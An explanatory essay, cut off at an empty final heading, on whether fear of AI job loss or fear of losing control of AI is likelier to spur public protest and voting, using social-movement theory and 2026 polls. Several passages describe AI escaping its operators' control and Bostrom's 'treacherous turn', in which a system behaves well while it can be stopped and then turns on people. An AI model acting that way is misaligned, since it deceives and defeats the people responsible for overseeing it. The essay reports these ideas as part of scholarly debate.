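# Job Loss or Loss of Control: Which Fear Is More Likely to Turn Public Worry About AI into Action

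## The two fears, and the step from worry to action

Surveys find that most people worry about artificial intelligence (AI) but few act on it. They seldom protest, donate or write to a legislator about AI, and they rarely count it among the issues that decide their vote. Two fears might change this. One is the fear of job displacement, where people lose paid work, or the chance to find it, because AI does the work instead. The other is the fear of loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can reliably stop or correct them.

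Researchers who study the dangers of AI fear loss of control mainly because it could lead to harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. They call the chance that AI causes such harm catastrophic risk. They care a good deal about which fear moves the public, because a government under pressure from people who have lost their jobs will probably pass different laws from one under pressure from people who fear a disaster. Some of the laws passed in response to job losses would do little to prevent a disaster.

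Diffuse concern is worry that people report when asked, but that does not change what they say unprompted, how they vote or what they do. Mobilized expression is action on a concern that is public or requires some sacrifice, such as protesting, striking, organizing, donating, contacting officials or voting on it. A trigger is an event or condition that turns diffuse concern into mobilized expression. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about, which is separate from her opinion of it. A voter can believe that AI is dangerous and still care far more about the rent. A translator who fears for her own income has a personal worry, while a pensioner who fears for the country's young graduates, or for humanity, has a societal one. A frame is the way a message presents an issue, including what the problem is, who is to blame and what to do about it.

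### Agreeing and turning up

The gap between holding a view and acting on it also exists on issues other than AI. In the 1980s, the sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a Dutch campaign against the deployment of cruise missiles. According to the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, 74 percent of the people they sampled opposed the missiles, and 4 percent went to a large demonstration against them. To attend, an opponent needed some contact with the peace movement, a belief that the demonstration would have some effect, acquaintances who were going, and a day free of illness or work.

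The same chapter has figures from Pennsylvania after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Of the nearby residents who agreed with the aims of a local protest organization, 13 percent took part in its activities. When researchers asked the others why they hadn't, 26 percent had never heard of the organization, 18 percent cited family and personal preoccupations, and only 4 percent denied that the problem was serious. People's own explanations may not be reliable, but these don't suggest that too little worry kept them at home. Klandermans accordingly separated the organizer's work of persuading people from that of getting them to take part, because people who are persuaded may still not turn up.

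### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives a well-known explanation of why people might not act on AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When the room held three real students, five out of eight groups did nothing, even once the smoke made them cough.

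Yudkowsky thinks nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while checking the others, sees calm faces, and takes them as evidence that all is well. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. He argues that a fire alarm breaks it despite being weak evidence of fire, since most alarms are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence. The alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears it and knows the others hear it too, which makes it socially safe to leave the building.

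He argued that AI will never supply such a signal short of a working AGI, because people will always be able to dispute the signs that come before it. He gave the example of chess, where some had expected that a machine able to beat the world champion would be a step towards general intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, observers mostly learned that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* adds Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI has passed all of these milestones without any wide agreement that AGI was close. Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeated the essay's closing advice in its *October 2017 Newsletter* that people can act despite feeling uncertain or wait until it is too late to help much.

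He wrote this for people who were putting off technical research on AI safety, so applying it to the general public goes beyond what he intended. His one prediction about the public, made in passing, was that any general panic would come by coincidence, perhaps after a Hollywood film, and would focus on fairly trivial dangers.

A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but small enough to leave time to respond. The explainer's example is an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A warning shot is not the same as a fire alarm, but it could serve as one if everyone interpreted it the same way. It could also fail, as the chess match did, if half the audience called it a software fault.

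Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, disagrees with Yudkowsky about fire alarms. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an actual alarm was ringing. The person alone got up to investigate, but the people surrounded by actors stayed put. She argues that groups mostly escape danger without relying on alarms, as evidence accumulates, discussion escalates, and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment. In her view, shame about looking frightened slows this process but doesn't stop it. A commenter on her LessWrong essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that the rarity of real alarms is the problem, because without them nothing creates common knowledge. Both can be right about the psychology. They disagree about pace, which matters most for AI because a slow build-up of concern is only useful if it finishes before the danger arrives.

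### Ten people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) turned the same intuition into a mathematical model. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of other people who must already be acting before that person will join. At that point the benefits of joining, as the person sees them, begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes and voting as well. A worker thinking of striking looks closely at how many colleagues have committed, because striking with only two others is dangerous.

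He used a crowd of a hundred, but the example also works with ten people whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two people are now acting, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have joined. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still start, but nobody would join, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to act.

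Let r(t) be the share of people acting at time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered group, it stops at one person in ten because only one person has a threshold of one or less.

| Group of ten | Thresholds | Average threshold | Number who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
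| Second person slightly more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Everyone keen, nobody willing to start | 1 for all ten | 1.0 | 0 |

The bottom row adapts an example from Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. This group is by far the keenest of the three, but it takes no action.

The effect does not depend on such artificial numbers. Granovetter also modeled a hundred people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the spread was narrow, at most about six people ended up acting. Once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, nearly all of them did, even though the average was still 25.

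A poll of average worry cannot show how close a public is to acting. Two countries could give identical answers to every question about AI, yet one could have mass protests and the other a single protester. Better questions would not fully solve the problem because people's thresholds for joining in, as Granovetter admitted, are hard to measure before they act.

Macy and Evtushenko, however, reran the model with a little randomness, so that people occasionally joined before reaching their threshold or held back after reaching it. In groups of a hundred or a thousand, most of the fragility vanished because someone eventually bridged the gap by accident, and the group's average interest became a better guide to the outcome. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable. A country is a very large group, which suggests that average worry matters to some extent. But most people watch their friends and colleagues,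 not the whole country, and that puts many of them back in small groups.

Studies of real protests give the model mixed support. González (2018), in *Collective Action in Networks*, used attendance records from the 2011 Chilean student protests and found that students skipped school on a protest day only when more than 40 percent of their network did, which fits the model well. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, found the opposite effect in Hong Kong. They asked more than 1,200 university students how many classmates they expected at an annual pro-democracy march, then told a random subset how many were planning to go. Students became less likely to march if they had guessed too low and more likely if they had guessed too high. Some apparently felt that they were no longer needed at the march. Cantoni and colleagues expect this effect mostly in long-running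 movements in partly free places, and think that a large expected turnout may draw more people to a single decisive confrontation. Protest about AI in a democracy doesn't closely resemble either case, so news of a big turnout could raise or lower turnout at the next protest.

### Views that people keep to themselves

Granovetter took people's preferences as given. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) added that people may not know one another's preferences. He separated a private preference, the position a person would take in a secret ballot, from a public preference, the one she admits to. When speaking out is risky and the opposition looks weak, many people state views they do not hold, which Kuran called preference falsification. A government that most citizens hate can then look secure, even to them. When a small shock makes the opposition look slightly bigger,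 a few people drop the pretence, which makes it less risky for the next few to do the same. Kuran's main case was the Iranian revolution, which people afterwards explained as inevitable, although the CIA had judged the Shah very secure 16 months before he fell and Ayatollah Khomeini himself had privately doubted that the revolution would succeed.

Kuran was writing about revolutions, and people don't go to prison for admitting they fear AI. But milder penalties may still be enough to keep people quiet. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein combined the ideas of hidden preferences and differing thresholds and applied them to democracies, including the cases of #MeToo and gay marriage, according to Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019). An employee might keep quiet about AI to avoid seeming obsolete, and someone who fears extinction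 might keep quiet to avoid sounding like science fiction.

People may be silent because they are hiding a strong worry or because they do not care very much, and silence alone cannot show which is true. Learning that their neighbours are worried too should lead many more people to act if their own worry is strong but hidden, and should have little effect if it is weak.

### What a trigger has to do, and how one would know

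A trigger can raise worry, lower people's thresholds for acting by changing what they stand to gain or lose, or make existing worry visible. For example, a worker whose job is going anyway risks less by striking. Yudkowsky's alarm makes existing worry visible without telling people anything new about the danger. In Granovetter's terms, more worry also lowers a threshold, since it raises the benefit of acting, but the distinction is still useful because an ordinary opinion poll would detect a rise in worry and could miss the other two changes. There is some evidence that visibility matters. *Friends Don't Let Friends Free Ride* (Eubank and Kronick, 2021) used phone records from Venezuela and found that people whose behaviour their peers could easily observe were much more likely to protest or sign a political petition than similar people in less visible positions.

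To count as mobilization, an action has to require people to give something up, such as time, a day's pay or a vote that would have gone elsewhere, or else reveal their view to people who know them. A burst of news coverage is not enough, and neither is a rise in the share of people who tell a pollster that they are worried. The people acting should give AI as their reason or make demands about it. Some of them should be newcomers, because a rally of advocacy groups' own staff doesn't show that anyone else has joined. There should also be more action than before the event being studied, or more than in similar places that the event did not affect.

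For job displacement, the best evidence would be that people who lost work to AI, or who live among those who did, act or vote differently from similar people elsewhere and blame AI for the losses. Blame matters because someone who loses a job to software and then votes against immigration has mobilized, but not about AI. For loss of control, the evidence would be that people whose jobs are safe and who were not harmed by an AI incident still act after it and demand limits on the systems themselves. An incident that frightened people for two weeks but did not change donations, calls to legislators or votes would count against the idea that fear of losing control leads to action. Evidence from a full catastrophe would come too late to be useful, so the evidence here has to come from smaller incidents, experiments and older technologies.

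The grievances may also combine. Workers could start a movement over wages and take up loss of control once they were organized. People would then have joined because of job displacement, even if some of their demands were about loss of control. Or a third grievance, such as electricity bills or harm to children, could bring out more people than either fear. In both cases, someone would have to ask the protesters why they came, because the size of the crowd would not show which concern had motivated them.

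## The arguments for each trigger

### Waiting for the right accident

The case for loss of control as a trigger rests mostly on the effects that accidents could have. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers how humanity might survive very powerful AI. One way is a worldwide ban on research that makes AI more capable. Decision-makers would have to believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that the danger outweighs the benefits. A serious accident could convince them of both. They would also have to act together, even though each company and country would gain by continuing the research alone. An accident could help rivals agree by giving them the same obvious thing to ban, such as the capability that caused the harm.

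Most AI accidents would not turn public worry into action. A small one would persuade few people, while a very large one is unlikely and might leave nobody alive to pass a law. People would also have to see that an AI system caused the harm and that engineers could not have prevented it with a minor change, and they will always be tempted to blame an operator or one faulty feature. Cappelen and colleagues think a near miss might be enough, but they find the historical record mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended airship travel and nuclear accidents slowed the building of reactors, but cars have kept getting bigger even though they kill more than a million people a year.

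Cappelen and colleagues conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden downside. In their example, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They therefore want safety advocates to put effort into "accident leveraging", their term for trying to turn an accident, once it happens, into a ban.

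In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) object that this strategy raises the chance of serious harm now for the sake of a ban that may never come. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they support causing accidents, or allowing them in the ordinary moral sense. That denial is harder to reconcile with their original article, where they wrote that anyone who takes the strategy seriously may have reason to prefer rules that hold companies liable after an accident over licensing rules, which would prevent more accidents.

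Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that the strategy would work. Like Yudkowsky, they think there may be no warning shot. They cite Nick Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while people can still stop it and acts against them once they cannot. But this worry is about systems that are good at deception, and clumsier ones might misbehave earlier, where people can see it.

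Another problem is that the argument barely involves the public. It depends on an accident convincing decision-makers, and a frightened government could restrict AI without any public protest. Fear of losing control would then have changed policy without turning public worry into action.

### From layoffs to a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred's alternative does depend on crowds. They expect AI to replace workers at many tasks in many sectors. If this happens quickly, unemployment will rise, because people need time to find new jobs and longer to retrain. Some won't retrain, because AI may have taken over the new work by the time they qualify. Unemployment makes people angry, and unions and economic justice groups organize them. Small businesses and employers' associations may join if AI threatens their finances too. Labour movements in different countries then press their governments to sign and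 enforce a global ban on frontier research, meaning research into AI more powerful than any that exists. The protesters would be defending their jobs, and protection from extinction would be a side effect.

Job losses have to come fast to turn worry into action. If jobs disappear gradually, some workers find new ones and politicians placate others with small concessions. The rest may blame themselves for not keeping their skills up to date, and never see themselves as victims of the same event. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, raises a similar concern in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?* He thinks job loss, unlike privacy or misinformation, could get people of both parties and every income to protest. But he notes that American screenwriters, actors, car workers and dockworkers have already gone on strike partly over automation or AI, and that their strikes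 were too far apart to grow into one movement.

Sterri and Skjelbred accept an uncomfortable implication of the need for speed. If workers have to suffer before they act, then labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income all delay the movement. People who want a ban might do better to oppose such measures and speed up automation. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that this is ethically dubious and could backfire, because skilled people without work might use AI to commit atrocities and frightened voters might turn to authoritarians. They defend the strategy by arguing that society generally lets firms replace workers with machines, provided the firms follow basic rules such as giving notice. That argument defends the firms, but it doesn't obviously defend an activist who opposes income support so that people will suffer enough to protest.

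There is also a practical problem, since workers are unlikely to follow organizers who helped put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some advocates could speed up automation while others build the coalition against it. They published this plan in an academic journal, though they admit that it might fail if it became public.

The backlash could also come too late. Companies face more obstacles in automating work than in building a more capable model, so a dangerous system might exist before many people have lost their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that frontier AI needs enormous investment, and that investors will stop paying unless they can expect a profit. Developers therefore have to release products as they go, and rapid automation should arrive before models that can threaten humanity.

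This reply has some force, but investors will pay for profits they expect much later, and a product can earn a great deal by helping employees without replacing them. AI systems could also speed up AI research itself, so capabilities might jump while most office work stayed the same. Sterri and Skjelbred observe that businesses have been slow to adopt AI that could already do much of their work. They take this as a reason to speed up automation, but it is also what we would expect if the objection were right.

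Cappelen and colleagues also know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field. They say it usually just delays automation, as with the Luddites. The nearest exception they offer is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. They also point out that unhappy American workers have little influence over Chinese policy, and that if European workers won a ban in Europe, the United States and China could carry on automating and pull ahead economically. A ban that followed an accident would face the same difficulty, although one accident might frighten several governments at once. Fast automation also makes AI harder to remove, because the economy may depend on it by the time people are angry enough to want a ban. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure whether this outweighs the extra public support for a ban.

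### How much unemployment

The political scientist Andrew Hall (2026), in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, makes a more specific forecast about a more modest outcome, a backlash against AI. He defines backlash as concrete demands for punitive policies, not just dislike of AI, and in May 2026 he thought the United States did not yet have one. He predicted that it would begin if the unemployment rate rose by at least two percentage points and people had a clear story that AI was to blame.

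Hall calls the number arbitrary but gives a reason for it. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A two-point loss would have turned Donald Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat, so politicians could hardly ignore a rise in unemployment of that size. Unemployment also sways many people who keep their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by how their neighbours and people like them are doing. A plumber with plenty of work may change his vote because his daughter can't find a first job. Hall also expects voters to be furious if AI makes the economy grow while people lose work, because they would not be sharing in the growth.

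As Hall admits, the estimates come mostly from ordinary downturns, when growth falls as unemployment rises. They also describe only how people vote, and someone can vote out a president over unemployment without wanting anything done about AI. The forecast therefore depends more on whether voters blame AI for job losses than on the exact number.

The unemployment rate may be the wrong measure to watch, because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Hall cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists predicted the effects of rapid AI progress. They expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030, about one point above their main forecast, but a more substantial fall over time in the share of people who have a job or are looking for one. If they are right, AI could take many jobs without raising unemployment by Hall's two points.

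The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that AI might put lawyers, accountants, journalists and programmers out of work before manual workers, and that this would probably provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years. He reasoned that these professionals are educated and politically active, that unemployment would give them time to organize, that some would have savings to live on, and that fear for their children's prospects would keep them angry. His other triggers included outrage at sexual and violent uses of AI. He expected the public to come to see the whole field as evil, so that researchers would leave it and investors would sell their shares, with or without a new law.

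Hall is less sure who would lose work first. Office jobs often combine many tasks, which makes them hard to automate completely, so simpler jobs might go sooner even if AI is worse at the tasks they involve. If he is right to be unsure, it is not yet clear whether the first large group of displaced workers would resemble Miller's articulate professionals.

### A sudden shock and someone to blame

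All these arguments assume that a sudden enough harm will lead people to protest. The sociologist Edward Walsh called such harms "suddenly imposed grievances" and showed in 1981 that anti-nuclear activity around Three Mile Island rose strongly after the accident. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, tested the idea on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which spread radiation across Europe. If a shock were enough by itself, neighbouring countries should have reacted similarly.

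Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests in newspaper reports from four countries and found that the level of protest differed between them. West Germany had a surge of mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage, while Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. France had slightly more protests than before but no significant rise in the number of protesters, and there was no change in the Netherlands.

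When the disaster happened, the Germans were already campaigning against a nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month earlier. The Social Democrats, a major opposition party, also opposed the plant. In the threshold model, the campaign supplied people willing to protest first. The Dutch movement had largely dissolved by then. Elections were also close, and the Dutch government quickly postponed its decision on new reactors. That left protesters with little to oppose, and only a few dozen people came to the Dutch rallies.

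Nobody could see or feel the radiation from Chernobyl, so people depended on others to tell them how worried to be. French authorities claimed that the radioactive clouds had stopped at the border, and few influential people contradicted them. In Germany, state and local governments closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables while the federal government insisted there was no acute danger. An AI system that had escaped its operators' control would be just as invisible to most people. Job losses are easier to notice, but people would still need someone to tell them that AI was the cause.

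Activists try to supply that explanation when they frame an issue, but they don't always succeed. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) describe a survey in which Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government or at politics in general. They suggest that a message is more likely to move people if activists can point to events that support it and if it matches the audience's everyday experience. That would favour job loss, because far more people will experience it in daily life than will encounter an out-of-control AI system.

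Koopmans and Duyvendak, however, found little support for the point about experience. France got 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power in 1988 and was the only one of the eight countries they compared where supporters outnumbered opponents, though opponents had been slightly ahead in 1978. Denmark, which had no nuclear power, had the largest anti-nuclear majority. Koopmans and Duyvendak think that people stop treating something as a problem when they see no chance of changing it, and the French government had built all the nuclear capacity it planned. Workers who came to see AI as inevitable might react the same way, even if many of their colleagues had lost their jobs.

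### How the two fears compare

Unions are ready to take up job loss. They have members, staff and money, and their members can strike, whereas Sterri and Skjelbred describe AI safety organizations as a small elite. The German response to Chernobyl suggests that having such organizations may be job loss's biggest advantage as a trigger. The advantage is smaller in the United States than it sounds, because programmers and customer service staff, who are among the workers most exposed to AI, mostly don't belong to unions.

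Job loss also gives people a personal stake. A worker who joins a campaign may save her own salary, but someone who campaigns against extinction protects everyone equally, so each person has a reason to leave the effort to others. Workers can do that too, but their colleagues will notice if they don't take part.

Workers can also win small concessions, such as one employer's promise to a union that AI will not replace its members. The obvious demand about loss of control is to stop building more powerful AI. That demand is simple, but no single employer or city can grant it. Cappelen and colleagues add that the line between permitted and forbidden systems would be fuzzy.

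Layoffs are visible, but the reason for them is often unclear, which weakens the case for job loss as the more visible trigger. Hall notes that unemployment among recent American graduates overtook the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started that trend. A graduate who gets no reply to an application never learns whether the job was automated. An AI accident would be rarer, but it would involve a particular system and usually an identifiable company.

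Blame may be easier to assign for loss of control than for job loss, because a few well-known companies build the most powerful systems. Someone who loses a job can blame the AI developer, but also the employer who made the cut, the government, foreign competition or themselves. After an accident, the other developers would probably blame one careless firm, so Cappelen and colleagues advise advocates to hold the whole industry responsible.

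Fear of extinction is more embarrassing to voice than worry about jobs, which sounds ordinary. Cappelen and colleagues quote an interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who said there was no emergency yet, just "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". If a man in his position feels odd saying it, a teacher at a parents' evening will probably feel odder.

Respectable allies can reduce the embarrassment. Benford found that American peace groups in the 1980s invited former defence insiders such as Daniel Ellsberg to speak at their rallies because audiences would take them seriously. The more these activists stressed how terrible and how close nuclear war was, the less able they felt to prevent it, and campaigners against loss of control are likely to have the same problem. The peace activists dealt with it by talking about duty, which gave people a reason to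 act even if they doubted that they would succeed.

### When unemployment makes people withdraw

Losing a job can make people withdraw from politics rather than organize. In *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described an Austrian village after the textile factory that supported it closed. Although the villagers had more free time than ever, they borrowed only about half as many library books as before and took less part in clubs and politics. The researchers found far more resignation than revolt. In *Economic Adversity and Voter Turnout* (1982), Steven Rosenstone reported that Americans who were unemployed or in financial trouble were less likely to vote. He argued that people struggling to get by have little attention left for politics.

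This counts against Miller's prediction, which relies on unemployed people using their free time to organize. The people of Marienthal were very poor, so an unemployed lawyer with savings might behave differently, at least until the savings ran out. Hall's forecast is less vulnerable to this objection, because most of the voters he has in mind still have jobs.

Sterri and Skjelbred think that a fast shock would prevent withdrawal, since workers who lose their jobs together are less likely to blame themselves. But the villagers of Marienthal became resigned even though their factory closed within about a year and the whole village could see that the closure was nobody's personal failing.

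Sterri and Skjelbred say, however, that workers might mobilize because they expect automation, before it reaches them. These workers have more power than unemployed people because they can still strike. Job displacement may therefore mobilize people mainly before they lose their jobs. Their action would then depend on a belief about the future, as action driven by fear of losing control does, although seeing friends lose their jobs would make the belief much easier to hold.

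### One issue or two

Katja Grace thinks it is a mistake to treat the two fears as separate (*AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, 2026). She compares asking someone which worries him more to asking whether he wears a seat belt to avoid flying through the windscreen or to avoid dying. The argument for extinction is that people will build AI that does everything better than they can, let it act independently, and fail to give it the right goals. One such system might kill everyone at once. But people could also lose their power in familiar ways, as AI systems earned more than they did, invested better and won more arguments. Unemployment is the most visible part of this. Grace finds it implausible that people could be useless as employees and still compete in politics.

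Grace accepts that either could happen without the other, and there are reasons to give those cases more weight than she does. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. People might keep their jobs in a world full of superior AI, though perhaps at wages too low to live on. Retired people often live well without jobs, and a country that shared out the profits of AI could in principle let everyone live that way. Human survival could be at risk even while unemployment was low, if AI systems tried to take the resources people hold and were strong enough to succeed.

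Her view fits best in a distant stage, when AI outperforms people at nearly everything. Before then, translators could lose their jobs to a system that cannot threaten anyone. Income support would help them but do nothing about a system that its operators cannot shut down, and requiring operators to prove that they can shut a system down would not save translators' jobs. A halt to more capable AI could partly address both fears, which is why Sterri and Skjelbred can hope that a workers' movement would also protect humanity. But a halt might do little for translators if the models already on sale can do their work.

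## What opinion polls show

The arguments for job loss as a trigger depend on many people fearing for their work, now or soon. Recent polls give some idea of how common that fear is. They are less helpful on loss of control, because pollsters have asked about it in such different ways that the share of Americans who appear worried ranges from a quarter to three-quarters.

### The country's jobs and one's own

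In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71 percent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 percent two years earlier, and 5 percent expected more. Other polls found similar results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten expected job cuts, and in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 percent expected them within ten years.

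Fewer people report worry when the question is about their own lives. In a June Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults for Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53 percent worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 37 percent did not. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. The lowest figure, about 18 percent, is the share of workers in a Gallup poll who thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years (LatestLY, 2026).

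| Subject of the question | Who answered | Date (2026) | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer US jobs within 10 years | Adults | May | 79% | Gallup |
| Fewer US jobs within 20 years | Adults | June | 71% | McClain and Park |
| Self or someone in the household losing work | Adults | June | 53% | Reuters |
| Own job becoming obsolete | Workers | August | 27% | Saad |
| Own job likely to go within five years | Workers | February | 18% | LatestLY |

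Part of this fall is arithmetic. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine workers in ten could have correctly predicted both that there would be fewer jobs and that they would keep their own. People can also worry about the jobs of others in their household. If two working partners each had an independent 27 percent chance of fearing for their own job, at least one would be worried in 47 percent of such couples, not far below the Reuters figure. This is only a rough check, since partners' worries are probably related and many households have one worker or none.

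Pew and Gallup also asked different questions. Pew asked for a prediction about the next two decades, and someone who expects fewer jobs by 2046 may not worry about it, particularly if she will have retired by then. Gallup asked workers how they felt about the near future, and about technology in general, not only AI.

Some of the gap is probably psychological too. People know their own job in detail, including the parts that AI does badly, but they learn about the rest of the economy from news of layoffs. Some polls show a similar gap on questions that go beyond jobs. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist*, more Americans expected AI to harm the economy than to help it, but they were split on what it would do to their own lives. But Pew Research Center (2026) found that more people expected a bad effect than a good one, both on society and on themselves.

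### The largest survey

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, and 64 percent of all respondents worried about it, according to Anthropic (2026). Respondents picked the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20 possible harms and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, so the 64 percent includes people who were only somewhat worried.

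The generous scoring is a better reason for caution than the AI company's interest in how the public sees AI, since the company is unlikely to invent a finding that most people fear what its products will do to jobs. It is also unclear whether respondents were expressing personal or societal worry, because a person can be personally concerned about other people's jobs. The result falls between Pew's figure for the country and the Reuters figure for the household, so it may reflect some of each.

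Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who did not use AI at all. Gallup's workplace surveys seem to show the opposite. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that frequent users were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their own job within five years, except where they had well-structured management. Both results could be true, because frequent users often work in occupations where AI is already useful, which would make them worry about their own jobs even if they were less worried about everyone else's. In that case, the people with the strongest personal reason to act are not the ones who are most pessimistic about the country in polls.

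### Which worries are growing

Personal worry is less common than societal worry, but it has grown quickly. The Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), in a Chinese-language report on the Gallup poll, says that 13 percent of workers feared obsolescence in 2017, 20 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in August 2026. The share was 34 percent among people aged 18 to 44 and 19 percent among older people.

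Answers to Pew's more general question have barely changed over the past three years. The share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and in 2026 it was 52 percent again. That number does not capture a rise of about a third, in a single year, in the share of workers who feared for their own jobs. It also hides an increase among adults under 30, from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026.

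*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the young adults in an August survey said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. They may be wrong about the cause, but Hall's forecast depends on what people blame. The article also describes an October poll of more than 7,300 adults by the research company CivicScience. People who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points, but pessimists about whether it would create jobs outnumbered optimists by 30 points. Americans therefore seem to expect a growing economy with less work in it, the combination that Hall thinks would make voters furious, though expecting it might soften the shock.

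Even at work, though, people worry more about cuts to their benefits than about technology. In the same Gallup poll, 33 percent of respondents feared such a cut, according to Sputnik. Benefits also topped the list when Gallup asked in 2023.

### Other countries

Pew also asked about jobs in a survey of 37 countries published in September 2026. Overall, more people expected AI to cause job loss than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Pessimism was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). Americans were the third most pessimistic, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

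Richer countries may be gloomier because more of their people do office work, which current AI systems can partly do. Whatever the reason, the labour pressure that Sterri and Skjelbred count on to bring about a global ban would probably be weaker in middle-income countries.

### Comparing the two fears

Few pollsters have asked the same people about both fears. One exception is the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organization at the University of Chicago. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported in October that about eight in ten adults in the center's poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the country's workers.

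The two fears may differ in strength despite the tie. Respondents rated each goal separately and never had to choose between them, and few people want AI to escape human control or workers to go unprotected. Respondents did distinguish between some goals, since only about half gave the same rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But two goals that almost everyone supports will get similar ratings even if people would fight much harder for one of them.

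In Anthropic's survey, a rogue AI destroying civilization came last among the 20 harms, at 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. That is less than half the figure for job loss. The wording probably explains some of the difference between the polls. "Under human control" could cover a faulty medical program or a weapon that picks its own targets, whereas the end of civilization is much more extreme and sounds to many people like a film. Timing could also explain some of it, since YouGov finished its interviews in December 2025 and Fortune describes the risk of AI evading human control as having recently become more pressing. Because the polls differed in both wording and date, they can't show how much each mattered.

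Loss of control also has no equivalent to the steps in the table above. On job loss, a pollster can ask about the country's jobs, then the household's, then the respondent's own, to see how personal the worry is. Human extinction would include the respondent and her household, so worrying about it for society should logically mean worrying about it for herself, but people don't seem to feel it that way.

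Weinberg hoped that job loss could move people in both parties to act, but there are some signs that this is getting harder. In late 2025, 67 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans in Anthropic's survey worried about job loss. In the Reuters poll of June 2026, the figures were 61 and 47 percent. The two polls used different questions, so the wider gap may not be a real change. In the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties still wanted workers protected and AI kept under human control.

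### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

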